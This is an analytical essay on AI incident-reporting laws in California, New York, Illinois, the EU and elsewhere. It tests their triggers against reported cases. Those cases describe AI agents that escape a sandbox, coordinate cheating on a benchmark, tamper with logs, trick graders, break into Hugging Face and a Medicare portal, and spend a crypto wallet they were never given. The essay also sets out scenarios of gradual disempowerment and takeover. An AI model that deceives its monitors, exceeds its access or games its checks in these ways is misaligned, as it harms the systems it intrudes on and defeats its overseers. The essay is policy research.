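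California's public-records law does not apply to the reports. Cal OES and the state's Attorney General may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. Cal OES must also send the legislature and governor a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an official list of reports due. These yearly figures could reveal a trend if reporting were broad, but the trigger is so narrow that there may be too few reported incidents to show one.

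Every frontier developer must report, but only large ones face the act's civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A developer counts as large if its annual revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have copied California's definition almost word for word. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). An earlier version tied safety incidents to a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, according to Sidhu and colleagues. The amended text (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*) uses California's four categories, the same figures for catastrophic risk and the same phrase, "single incident".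 Illinois's SB 315 (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*) does too. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

The three laws differ mainly in their deadlines and recipients.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty begins | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
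| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline starts when the developer | discovers the incident | determines that an incident occurred, or has facts supporting a reasonable belief that it did | has facts supporting a reasonable belief that an incident occurred |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Recipient of normal reports | Office of Emergency Services | an office within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General |
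| State's first yearly report due | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |

The date for New York comes from the codified section, New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026). In Illinois, the duties to publish a safety framework and undergo audits begin only in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). But the section on incident reports sets no later date, so it should apply from the day the act takes effect.

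The difference in when the deadline starts may matter more than its length. In California, a developer that is still analysing its logs can argue that it hasn't yet discovered a critical safety incident. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours begin once the developer knows enough to support a reasonable belief that one has occurred, even if it hasn't reached a conclusion. This makes delay harder, but the incident must still be one of the same four kinds. A developer can therefore have nothing to report even when it is certain that control is weakening, if nobody has been hurt.

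New York and Illinois also have a better way to correct the trigger. Their agencies' yearly reports must include any recommended updates to the law, which could cover the definition of a critical safety incident. SB 53 directs California's annual review at the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, which determine who must report rather than what. In New York, a large developer that fails to report also faces higher penalties for repeated violations, up to $3 million each.

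The matching definitions are convenient for companies. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) welcomed New York's choice to follow existing rules instead of adding to a patchwork, and Davis Wright Tremaine describes the three laws as a de facto national standard. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes signs of a wider consensus on frontier AI, which includes bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. From January 2027, a developer that operates in all three states will report some incidents three times. But because the definitions share the same gaps, a failure that doesn't trigger a report in California normally won't trigger one in the other two states either.

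### Other countries and the OECD

The OECD's definition of an AI incident is much broader and covers a "circumstance or series of events" as well as a single event. As Sidhu and colleagues quote it, the development, use or malfunction of AI systems must lead, directly or indirectly, to harm to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. The harm doesn't have to be serious. "Series of events" allows events to be counted together, and "circumstance" could include a standing condition with no clear beginning. The OECD has a separate term, "AI hazard", for events and circumstances that could plausibly lead to such harm. That term covers near misses, and it would also cover the hospital whose doctors have stopped checking proposals but whose patients are still unharmed.

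The OECD's definition can be this broad because it doesn't oblige anyone to report. The OECD intends it as a common benchmark for governments, companies and incident databases. A law that required companies to report every circumstance that might plausibly lead to harm would need some further limit, or they would have to report most of what they do.

Few governments have created a reporting duty of any kind. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the EU and nineteen countries that have no frontier developer. Of its 105 records on serious-incident reporting, 27 are provisions that require or recommend some form of reporting, and 78 are confirmed findings that a provision does not exist. These figures count provisions and gaps, not countries. Eight of the twenty jurisdictions have no reporting duty, including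 Canada, Switzerland and Taiwan, and France and Germany have one only through EU law.

Most of the 27 provisions would also be difficult to enforce. Nineteen state no consequence for failing to report, and only three state both a deadline and a consequence. Two of those are in EU law, and the third is a Brazilian resolution that gives courts 72 hours to report problems with their own generative AI. Outside the EU, no provision in the sample that is in force requires providers to report serious AI incidents.

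In their survey, Schwab and colleagues also found no binding duty to report a near miss and no equivalent of the financial rules that make firms combine related incidents. Both findings are especially relevant to gradual failures. Each duty also covers only what one organisation controls, such as a provider's own model. If the same failure appears in five companies' models, or several products slowly harm the same group of people, no authority is responsible for combining the reports. This would limit even a well-designed trend trigger if it applied to each company separately.

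South Korea has come closest to covering harm before it happens, but only in finance. Its AI Framework Act places binding obligations on providers of powerful models, but neither the act nor its enforcement decree creates a channel for reporting incidents. Separate 2026 guidelines ask financial companies to report immediately if an AI incident that could grow into a systemic risk has occurred *or may occur*. Under that wording, a bank could perhaps report that its staff were losing the ability to overrule a lending model. But the guidelines are voluntary and set no penalty. In mid-2026 the government was also consulting on a draft notification for operators of the most powerful models, which Schwab and colleagues think may close part of the gap.

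China's reporting requirements come mainly from rules about content and cybersecurity. Its 2023 interim measures on generative AI require providers that discover illegal content to stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities. Separate cybersecurity rules require network operators to report larger incidents within hours. The duty to report illegal content can apply before anyone is harmed, but it covers what a model produces, not people's growing dependence on it.

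A broader assessment of 24 countries in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. This study and the survey of middle powers used different samples and methods, so their agreement is fairly good evidence that the gap is widespread.

The table compares the main regimes.

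| Regime | What counts | Near misses | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | An incident or malfunction that leads to one of four kinds of harm | Only as supporting information in a report on a serious incident, or in some updates to a company's safety documents | No general rule; several similar serious incidents may share a report |
| California, New York and Illinois | Four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require harm | Only deception of the developer that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | No rule; catastrophic harm must come from "a single incident" |
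| OECD definitions (not binding) | An event, circumstance or series of events that leads to harm | Yes, as hazards | Possible for a "series of events", but with no method for adding them up |
| South Korea's financial guidelines (voluntary) | An AI incident that could grow into a systemic risk | Yes, if such an incident "may occur" | No |
| Brazil's resolution for courts | Adverse events involving generative AI in the judiciary | No | No |
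| China's generative AI measures | Illegal content and illegal use that a provider discovers | Illegal content counts even if it has harmed nobody | No |

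## How have the triggers performed on actual cases?

The EU's rules on high-risk systems do not apply yet, and companies' reports on general-purpose models go to officials, not the public. Most of the public evidence therefore comes from California, whose reporting duty has applied since January 2026. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's servers, and California's officials concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report the break-in.

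### The attack on Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which runs a public platform for AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its production systems. Hugging Face didn't know whose agent it was, and many experts suspected a foreign government (Bailey, 2026, *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company*). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Fortune (2026) reported that a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert on 19 July. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and on 21 July it said so publicly.

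The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off the safety filters that normally stop its models from hacking, and it had meant to keep the agents off the internet. They reached the internet anyway and looked for the test's answers on Hugging Face's systems.

OpenAI let three outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research study the agents' behaviour. One of them, Greenblatt (2026), reports that between 7 and 13 July about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat, and that 700 of them joined the attack. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. They also read 956 stored secrets, such as access credentials, inside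 OpenAI.

At a California Assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

The spokesperson's reply is reasonable as a general principle. AI companies suffer stolen passwords and fraudulent emails like everyone else, and a state office for frontier AI has little use for reports about them. But in this case the company's own models carried out the attack without its knowledge, which seems close to the centre of what a law on frontier AI should cover.

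The ruling follows from the law's emphasis on harm. Nobody died or was injured, so neither the loss-of-control nor the stolen-weights category could apply, and the damage was far from catastrophic. Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their own models gained unauthorised access to outside systems, and Mission Local notes that SB 53 didn't cover those incidents either. The EU's Code of Practice might have fit better, since it sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches.

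The lack of a reporting duty did little to delay public disclosure in this case. If the attack had been reportable, OpenAI would have had 15 days from discovering it, until about 4 August, and it disclosed the attack publicly after one day. But Hugging Face had already disclosed the break-in by then, so OpenAI's speed is weak evidence of what a company does when nobody else has noticed.

### Did the agents deceive OpenAI?

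The remaining clause, on deception, does not require harm. In July, before OpenAI had published its technical report, Arnold and Llerena applied the clause to the attack and found every element they examined uncertain.

They began with whether the models used deceptive techniques against their developer. The models had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen information, which might count as deception. But the models might also have been using every available means to finish the task, and the public evidence at the time wasn't enough to tell whether they had tried to hide what they did. Later evidence strengthens the case for deception. Greenblatt reports that agents worked together for days to trick the scoring program into accepting cheats, and that they tried to tamper with logs. Falsifying a log is deceptive in the ordinary sense, whether or not models have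 intentions.

The deception must also aim to subvert the developer's "controls or monitoring". Logs are a form of monitoring, so tampering with them probably qualifies, though OpenAI could reply that the agents did it to raise their score, not to escape supervision. The scoring program is harder to classify as a control or monitoring because its purpose is to measure a model's skill, not restrain it.

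SB 53's exception for evaluations probably doesn't help OpenAI, because it covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". In Arnold and Llerena's reading, OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking skill in a controlled environment, not deception or an attack on a real company. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but that describes the exception more broadly than the statute does.

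On the last element, a "materially increased catastrophic risk", the case for reporting is stronger than Arnold and Llerena allow. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk lists models that carry out cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight or evade their developer's control, and the agents did both. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot". Hundreds of agents did this together, which nobody had seen before, so a very large attack of the same kind looks more likely than it did in June. But the clause requires the incident to *demonstrate* a material increase, and a developer can always argue that it demonstrates a contained attack with modest damage.

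Cal OES's conclusion is therefore defensible, but I don't think it is the only possible one. OpenAI had to make the same judgement by itself before the state knew anything.

 

The state might not have learned much from a report anyway. Arnold and Llerena list questions that the short statement required by SB 53 would leave open. One is whether the company had already seen similar incidents that should have alerted it to the risk, and OpenAI had seen such incidents.

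### What OpenAI had seen since May

The dates below come from Axios and from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a first note for other agents, asking for a missing file |
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
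| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; staff trace it to agents using the message board and decide not to stop the evaluation |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity causes an outage, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
| 8 July | After OpenAI's repairs, agents regain internet access and rebuild the message board |
| 10–13 July | Agents obtain Hugging Face credentials and break into its servers |
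| 19 July | Another alert starts the investigation that leads OpenAI to its own agents |

None of the steps before 10 July came close to meeting SB 53's trigger. Each also had a modest explanation on its own, such as a stray note or an overloaded service. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board, although other staff had seen it in May and June. The company had most of the relevant information, but nobody had combined it, so the failure occurred inside one firm before any question of reporting arose.

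The training data come closest to a record of gradual failure. After the attack, OpenAI measured how often agents had probed off-limits parts of their environment and how often they had shared data with each other without permission. Both rates rose during a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the attack. Training had also rewarded some of this behaviour. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software broke into the original, copied it and received a high reward. Rewarded behaviour becomes more likely, so each unnoticed cheat could lead to more.

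A trend trigger set on either rate might have fired weeks before the attack. But OpenAI calculated the rates only afterwards, using monitors it had improved with hindsight, and it had not run such monitors on the evaluations where the attack began. It estimates that its current alarm for individual dangerous actions would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Nobody has published an estimate of how much earlier a limit on the rising rates would have worked.

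The rates would also have needed careful interpretation, because a rise might have meant that the model had become worse, that the tests had become harder or that the safeguards were weaker. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. In a later test, OpenAI found that models' tendency to compromise its infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT.

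Most of what the public knows about May and early June comes from OpenAI. According to Mission Local, the company limited the outside researchers to activity between 26 June and 13 July, and the researchers agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. This scope was sensible for explaining an attack, but it left out the first six weeks of the build-up.

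### Nineteen published cases

In September 2026 OpenAI introduced a voluntary framework for disclosing misalignment, meaning behaviour that a model's developer did not authorise and would not have wanted. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the company's disclosure page listed 19 cases by 16 October. In one, a model bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and spent money from the wallet to complete a task.

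The cases date from January to 6 October and average about two a month. If they were spread evenly, about four would fall in May and June. Forlini reports that most of the cases occurred in those two months, which means at least ten. A count of cases by the month they occurred would have risen steeply just before the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI could not have drawn that graph in June because it didn't yet know about many of the cases. The four cases it added in October had all happened in June, and it learned of three of them only in August or September. The model spent the cryptocurrency on 26 June, and OpenAI discovered this at least 67 days later. If OpenAI had reported each case to a regulator when it discovered it, the regulator's count would probably have peaked in late summer, after the attack and after OpenAI had begun to tighten its controls. A trend trigger can give warning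 only if someone looks for cases at a steady rate while they are happening.

The cluster in May and June is also weaker evidence than it looks. OpenAI chose which cases to publish, and it searched its records after an attack in July, so it may have searched the preceding weeks most thoroughly. The page gives the number of cases but not the number of runs, so readers can't calculate a rate. Automated graders, which OpenAI uses to judge other models' work, can also be unreliable. In the hospital case a grader did not consistently flag the behaviour as a problem, and in the October case the grader itself tried to upload fraudulent reports.

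A voluntary count can also leave out repeats. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The activity went back to mid-May. OpenAI had known for weeks but kept quiet because the misalignment was "similar to the ones we'd shared", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. That is a fair reason not to issue another press statement, but a count that leaves out similar incidents can't show whether they are becoming more frequent.

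The wiki incident also shows that a change can be enormous relative to its baseline and still harm almost nobody. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the incident doesn't fit cleanly into any of the harm categories in the EU's Code. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune that the transparency laws passed in the US "wouldn't actually cover these events" either.

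### Eighty-three days to tell Australia

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public.

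Nobody at the agency noticed the email for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company had taken "way too long" to inform the government, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). The government said the agent had accessed no personal information.

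OpenAI took 83 days to notify Australia, and for up to 54 of them it had not recorded the breach. A reporting deadline would have shortened only the remaining time. If a rule like California's had covered the case and required a report to Australia within 15 days of discovery, OpenAI would have had until 27 August, counting from 12 August. That is still 69 days after the breach. Under a 72-hour limit, it would have had until 15 August, 57 days after the breach. To get a much earlier report, a law would have to require companies to look for such behaviour as well as report what they find.

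The delay in Canberra matters too. A public tip line is a poor place to report a government breach, and an agency that receives a report still has to recognise what it is. Both problems would be worse with a report of a gradual trend, which has no stolen file or broken server to catch the reader's attention.

### Ten cases and eight criteria

OpenAI's cases all involve one company and mostly one kind of behaviour. The stress test by Gomez and colleagues covers more ground. For each of their ten incidents, they asked whether their eight criteria for international escalation would have caught it, at which step and on what evidence. They also varied the facts, for instance the number of countries affected, to see when the answer changed. An assessor works through the criteria in order:

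1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. Does an existing legal exclusion apply, such as one for military use?
3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leave the developer's hands, or did the developer lose control of it? If so, the incident escalates even without confirmed harm.
4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones within a set period? If so, the assessor treats them as one.
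5. Has a recognised kind of harm occurred, and does it reach level 4 on a five-level severity scale?
6. Does containing the incident require countries to coordinate?
7. Would permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness in other systems or countries?

The assessor escalates an incident if countries need to coordinate, and issues an alert if they need to share information or offer support. Otherwise, the assessor discards the incident.

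| Incident | Result | Did the result depend on grouping incidents? |
|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers use Claude Code for espionage | Escalate | No |
| Grok users create sexualised images of real people | Escalate | Yes |
| Researchers get into Moltbook's exposed database | Alert | No |
| Chatbot users suffer psychological harm | Escalate | Yes |
| A coding agent publicly attacks a software maintainer | Alert | No |
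| Indian authorities stop an alleged ricin plot | Discard | No |
| Israel's military reportedly uses AI to identify targets | Discard | No |
| OpenAI allegedly fails to warn police before a school shooting | Discard | No |
| Russian military intelligence runs an influence campaign with AI-written news | Escalate | Yes |
| A pro-Kremlin network plants disinformation in chatbots' training data | Escalate | Yes |

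Five of the ten incidents were escalated, but only the espionage case qualified as a single event. The other four depended on criterion 4. The ricin plot was discarded because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part in it, military use because it fell under an exclusion, and the school shooting because AI did not cause it.

The Grok and chatbot cases show the effect of grouping most clearly. No single image or conversation reaches level 4, so without criterion 4 an assessor would have examined thousands of minor incidents and escalated none. Grouping lets the assessor judge the severity of the whole pattern, and Gomez and colleagues found both cases serious enough to escalate on that basis.

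That judgement is less certain than the table suggests. Under the scale's numerical definitions, the chatbot case, like the Grok case, scored 3 in several categories of harm but never reached 4. The scale has no rule for adding those scores together, so the result "escalate" depends on the assessors' view that several moderate harms amount to a severe one. Another team could have grouped the same incidents but stopped at level 3, which would have led to a different result.

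### Four reasons for missed cases

Gomez and colleagues attribute under-detection to four design patterns. The 2026 cases partly test this explanation, because the stress test compared its criteria with the law as it stood in April.

The best-supported pattern is that laws require confirmed harm even when the danger is visible earlier. In the Hugging Face attack, for example, the developer's loss of control would probably have triggered escalation under criterion 3 of the eight criteria, but it did not count under SB 53 without an injury.

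The triggers also apply to one incident at a time, so they miss harms that accumulate. Grok's images are the clearest example. OpenAI's 19 cases also fit, although grouping them would have helped only if someone had found them sooner.

A third weakness is that some legal thresholds are impractical to test. Gomez and colleagues cite the EU's clause on fundamental rights, which a developer would have to translate into signals it can observe in its own data. SB 53's "materially increased catastrophic risk" is also impractical to test, as the argument over the Hugging Face attack showed.

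The remaining pattern is that rules built for discrete events are applied to standing conditions. This pattern matters most for gradual failures but has the least evidence, mainly the chatbot case. The Hugging Face attack can't confirm it because the attack was a discrete event, with a date, a victim and a list of damaged servers. Gomez and colleagues propose monitoring standing conditions against tolerances instead.

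Gomez and colleagues argue that better triggers would not be enough, because a trigger also depends on agreed definitions and on data that somebody collects. OpenAI's missing monitors support this point. The cases give less support to their claim that early signs of danger are visible almost entirely to developers. Hugging Face detected the attack on its own systems before OpenAI understood it, and outside researchers exposed the wiki posts. In the Russian influence campaign, the evidence came from intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors, and Gomez and colleagues concede that pooling all the developers' data would not have revealed the campaign. A reporting duty that falls only on developers would miss some of this evidence.

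The stress test has other limits. The same team wrote the criteria, chose the cases and judged the results, and it acknowledges that other assessors might judge differently. It picked incidents to cover particular kinds of risk, so the rate of five escalations in ten doesn't estimate how often real incidents deserve attention. It also tested the cases against its own criteria, not against the statutes, and inferred the statutes' weaknesses from reading them.

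Gomez and colleagues misread SB 53 in two places. They write that stolen weights count if the theft leads to "death, bodily injury, or property damage", but they cite section 1107, which belongs to the law's whistleblower rules. The definition for incident reports, in section 22757.11, leaves out property damage, so a theft that destroyed $10 million of equipment but hurt nobody would not be reportable. They also describe the deception clause as covering deceptive techniques that subvert the developer's controls, omitting the requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk, which largely decided the Hugging Face case. Both errors make California's trigger look broader than it is, so correcting them strengthens the paper's criticism.

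None of the ten cases was a gradual loss of control. Gomez and colleagues classify only one under loss of control, a single episode in which one coding agent attacked a software maintainer. Nobody has yet tested these criteria, or any others, on a case like the hospital's, in which people slowly stop checking a system that appears to work.

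## Which gradual losses of control would cross no trigger?

Several researchers argue that whole societies could lose control of AI in much the same way as the invented hospital whose doctors stop checking an AI system's proposals. They argue that this could happen without a rogue system seizing power, and perhaps without any event that a company could report. Nobody can test these arguments directly yet, because they are mostly about the future. But some of the changes they predict have started to show up in data, and these can be compared with the triggers in existing law.

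### Losing control without a decisive event

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave the best-known early account in an essay, *What failure looks like* (2019). It starts from the fact that trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure over a short time. A campaign can find out by experiment which messages persuade people to vote for a candidate. No such experiment tells those people whether the candidate would bring about the society they want. AI widens this gap because it can try far more strategies than people can. Christiano expects the consequences to unfold roughly as follows:

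1. Companies, police forces and governments use AI to pursue measurable stand-ins for what people want, such as profit or a fall in reported crime.
2. The stand-ins come apart from the real goals. The police, for instance, reduce complaints by suppressing them.
3. People notice and correct the measures, which works for a while.
4. The systems become too complex for people to correct unaided, so they give that job to AI as well, and it again pursues something measurable.
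5. Large attempts at reform meet resistance from the many systems still pursuing the old measures.

People would be getting richer during much of this, and experts would disagree about whether anything was wrong. Christiano doubts there would be a moment when most people agreed that things had gone wrong. The argument applies to incident reporting too, because the number of reportable incidents is a figure that a company could use AI to reduce, either by preventing incidents or by making them harder to recognise.

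Christiano also describes a mechanism that ends more suddenly. Training keeps whatever behaviour scores well, and an AI system that sought influence would score well, since doing a job well helps it gain responsibility. Selecting systems that seem trustworthy doesn't solve the problem, because it also favours systems that only seem trustworthy. Influence-seeking systems would mostly be useful at first, with an occasional serious failure. Eventually society would depend on so many of them that it could not recover if they all failed together, which a war or a large cyberattack might cause. Control could also be lost without visible destruction. For example, military leaders might give an order and find that nobody carries it out.

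According to the essay, people who are good at fixing small failures may never see a medium-sized one. This would be a problem for event triggers because incident laws depend on medium-sized failures, which are serious enough to report but still leave time to act.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive from accumulative loss. On the accumulative path, various AI systems each do modest damage in one part of society. The damage spreads through the links between the economy, politics and the military, and the disruptions worsen one another. Society can partly recover in between but grows more fragile overall, until a shock it would once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

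Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Fakes have degraded public debate, surveillance has reduced trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents, and market crashes, riots and wars follow. The scenario shows how these failures could combine, but not how likely that is. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out, and replies that today's world is far more tightly connected. That makes a worldwide collapse more plausible, but doesn't show that it would be permanent.

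Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a path that needs neither power-seeking AI systems nor a final disaster:

1. Economies, states and cultures mostly serve people. This is partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials.
2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in more and more of these roles. Firms and governments that insist on close human oversight fall behind those that don't.
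3. As the need for people shrinks, so does their influence. A state that lives on taxes from AI companies' profits has less reason to listen to its citizens than one that lives on taxes from their wages.
4. Losses in one area spread to others. Companies use their new wealth to influence politics and public opinion, which makes further automation easier.
5. People end up unable to command resources or change outcomes, even though each AI system may be doing what its owner asked.

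Repairing one part can weaken another. If the government supports everyone who has lost their job, those people keep an income but depend on a state that no longer needs their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off but lose their say, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to afford necessities. The argument depends most on step 3, which is also the hardest to test because no modern state has ever been able to do without its people's work.

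These accounts differ on whether there is a final event that could be reported. Kasirzadeh's path ends in one, and a cyberattack that permanently disabled power grids would meet the EU's test for critical infrastructure. The company responsible would have two days to report it, but a global collapse would already be under way. The path that Kulveit and colleagues describe can reach its end without any such event. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as a risk with no single agent behind it and no single defining event. If that is correct, there would be no incident to trigger a report and no one company responsible for filing it.

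### AI does more of AI development

AI companies use their models to write code, run experiments and assess results for the next generation of models. As the models improve, researchers give them larger tasks, and the output grows faster than people can read it. Human review of code has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

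A company can relieve that bottleneck by reviewing less or by letting AI do the reviewing. Either way, a flaw in one model is more likely to reach the next through the code, training data or tests it produced. Anthropic has warned that if AI systems began to improve themselves without human help, occasional misaligned behaviour could build on itself, becoming more common and harder to explain until people lost control of them, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

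The best measurement so far is Anthropic's estimate that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Campbell (2026) reported the figure in September in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The measure is one of a set that Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes for the whole industry. The share grew more than 26-fold in six months, a pace that cannot last because it would take the share past 100% in another two and a half months.

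The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models and covers one company. People still oversee the work it counts as "led". A separate test points in the same direction. The Next Web reports that, at difficult points in real projects, Claude matched human researchers' judgement about the next step 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, says the evidence depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. METR, an outside evaluator, saw internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

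### People review less of what agents do

Many AI agents ask for permission before they act. A new user reads each request, but after several hundred harmless ones, reading them feels like a waste of time, and the user switches to automatic approval. A long harmless record is weak evidence about rare dangers. If 1 action in 100 were harmful, a user would have about a 5% chance of seeing 300 harmless ones in a row. If 1 in 10,000 were harmful, the chance would be about 97%, so a record of 300 harmless actions would be almost no evidence against a danger that rare.

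Anthropic studied this behaviour among users of Claude Code, its programming agent, and published the results in February 2026. New users turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with at least 750 sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, at a rate of about 9%, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times, according to notes on the study by jc-aiwiki, an online collection of AI research summaries.

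The agents also worked alone for longer. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, a summary posted on a professional forum, reports that the longest runs, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes over three months. The typical run stayed at about 45 seconds, so a regulator who watched only typical runs would have missed the increase.

Part of the rise in automatic approval has innocent explanations. Anthropic acknowledges in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026, reprinted by The Greek Courier) that Claude Code's default settings make users approve every action, and that some people may have been adjusting the product to their taste. The 20% and 40% figures compare users with different amounts of experience, so they don't show that review is falling across all users from year to year. People who distrusted the agent may also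 have stopped using it long before their 750th session.

### Cheating spreads among agents

An agent "reward hacks" when it gets credit for a task without doing it as intended, for example by altering the test that checks its work. When agents work in teams, others can copy one agent's cheat. Each agent that copies it sets an example for its own neighbours, so the behaviour can spread even if very few agents would have cheated alone.

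Whether the habit dies out or takes over depends on how readily agents copy it. Suppose three honest agents see each cheating agent. If each honest agent has a 30% chance of copying the cheating, 10 cheating agents lead to about 9 more, those lead to about 8, and the cheating dies out. If the chance is 40%, 10 lead to 12, those lead to about 14, and the cheating spreads until few honest agents are left. A small change in the agents, or in how many others they can see, could therefore determine whether cheating dies out or takes over.

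In the Hugging Face case, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents used a message board to help each other cheat. But the case can't be used to measure how cheating spreads. Many of those agents might have cheated alone, since training had already rewarded some similar behaviour.

To measure how cheating spreads between agents, a developer could give two groups the same tasks, let only one group see a teammate cheat, and compare how often each group cheats. The developer would still need to check the result against ordinary work, where tasks and safeguards differ.

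### Users hand over their judgement

Someone asks a chatbot whether their partner is treating them badly. The chatbot gives a confident verdict and drafts a message, which the person sends unchanged. If this goes well, the person asks sooner next time and thinks less beforehand. No single conversation has much effect, but over a year the person may stop forming their own view before asking the chatbot.

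In *Who's in charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) measured "disempowerment potential" in 1.5 million conversations with Claude. This is the risk that a conversation leads someone to a distorted view of reality, to value judgements that are not really their own, or to actions that conflict with their values. Severe potential appeared in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations, and Gomez and colleagues note that it became more common between late 2024 and late 2025.

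That is fewer than 1,500 conversations in the sample. At the same rate, a company that handled 100 million conversations a day could have up to 100,000 such cases daily. Users are also unlikely to complain about them, since Sharma and colleagues found that people gave higher ratings to conversations with more disempowerment potential.

The study measures a risk visible in the text of a conversation, so it does not show how many people went on to act against their own values. The increase over time might also mean that people had begun bringing more personal problems to Claude, rather than that they had become more dependent or that Claude had become worse at handling such problems. Even then, more people would be letting an AI system settle personal questions for them.

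### Institutions come to need people less

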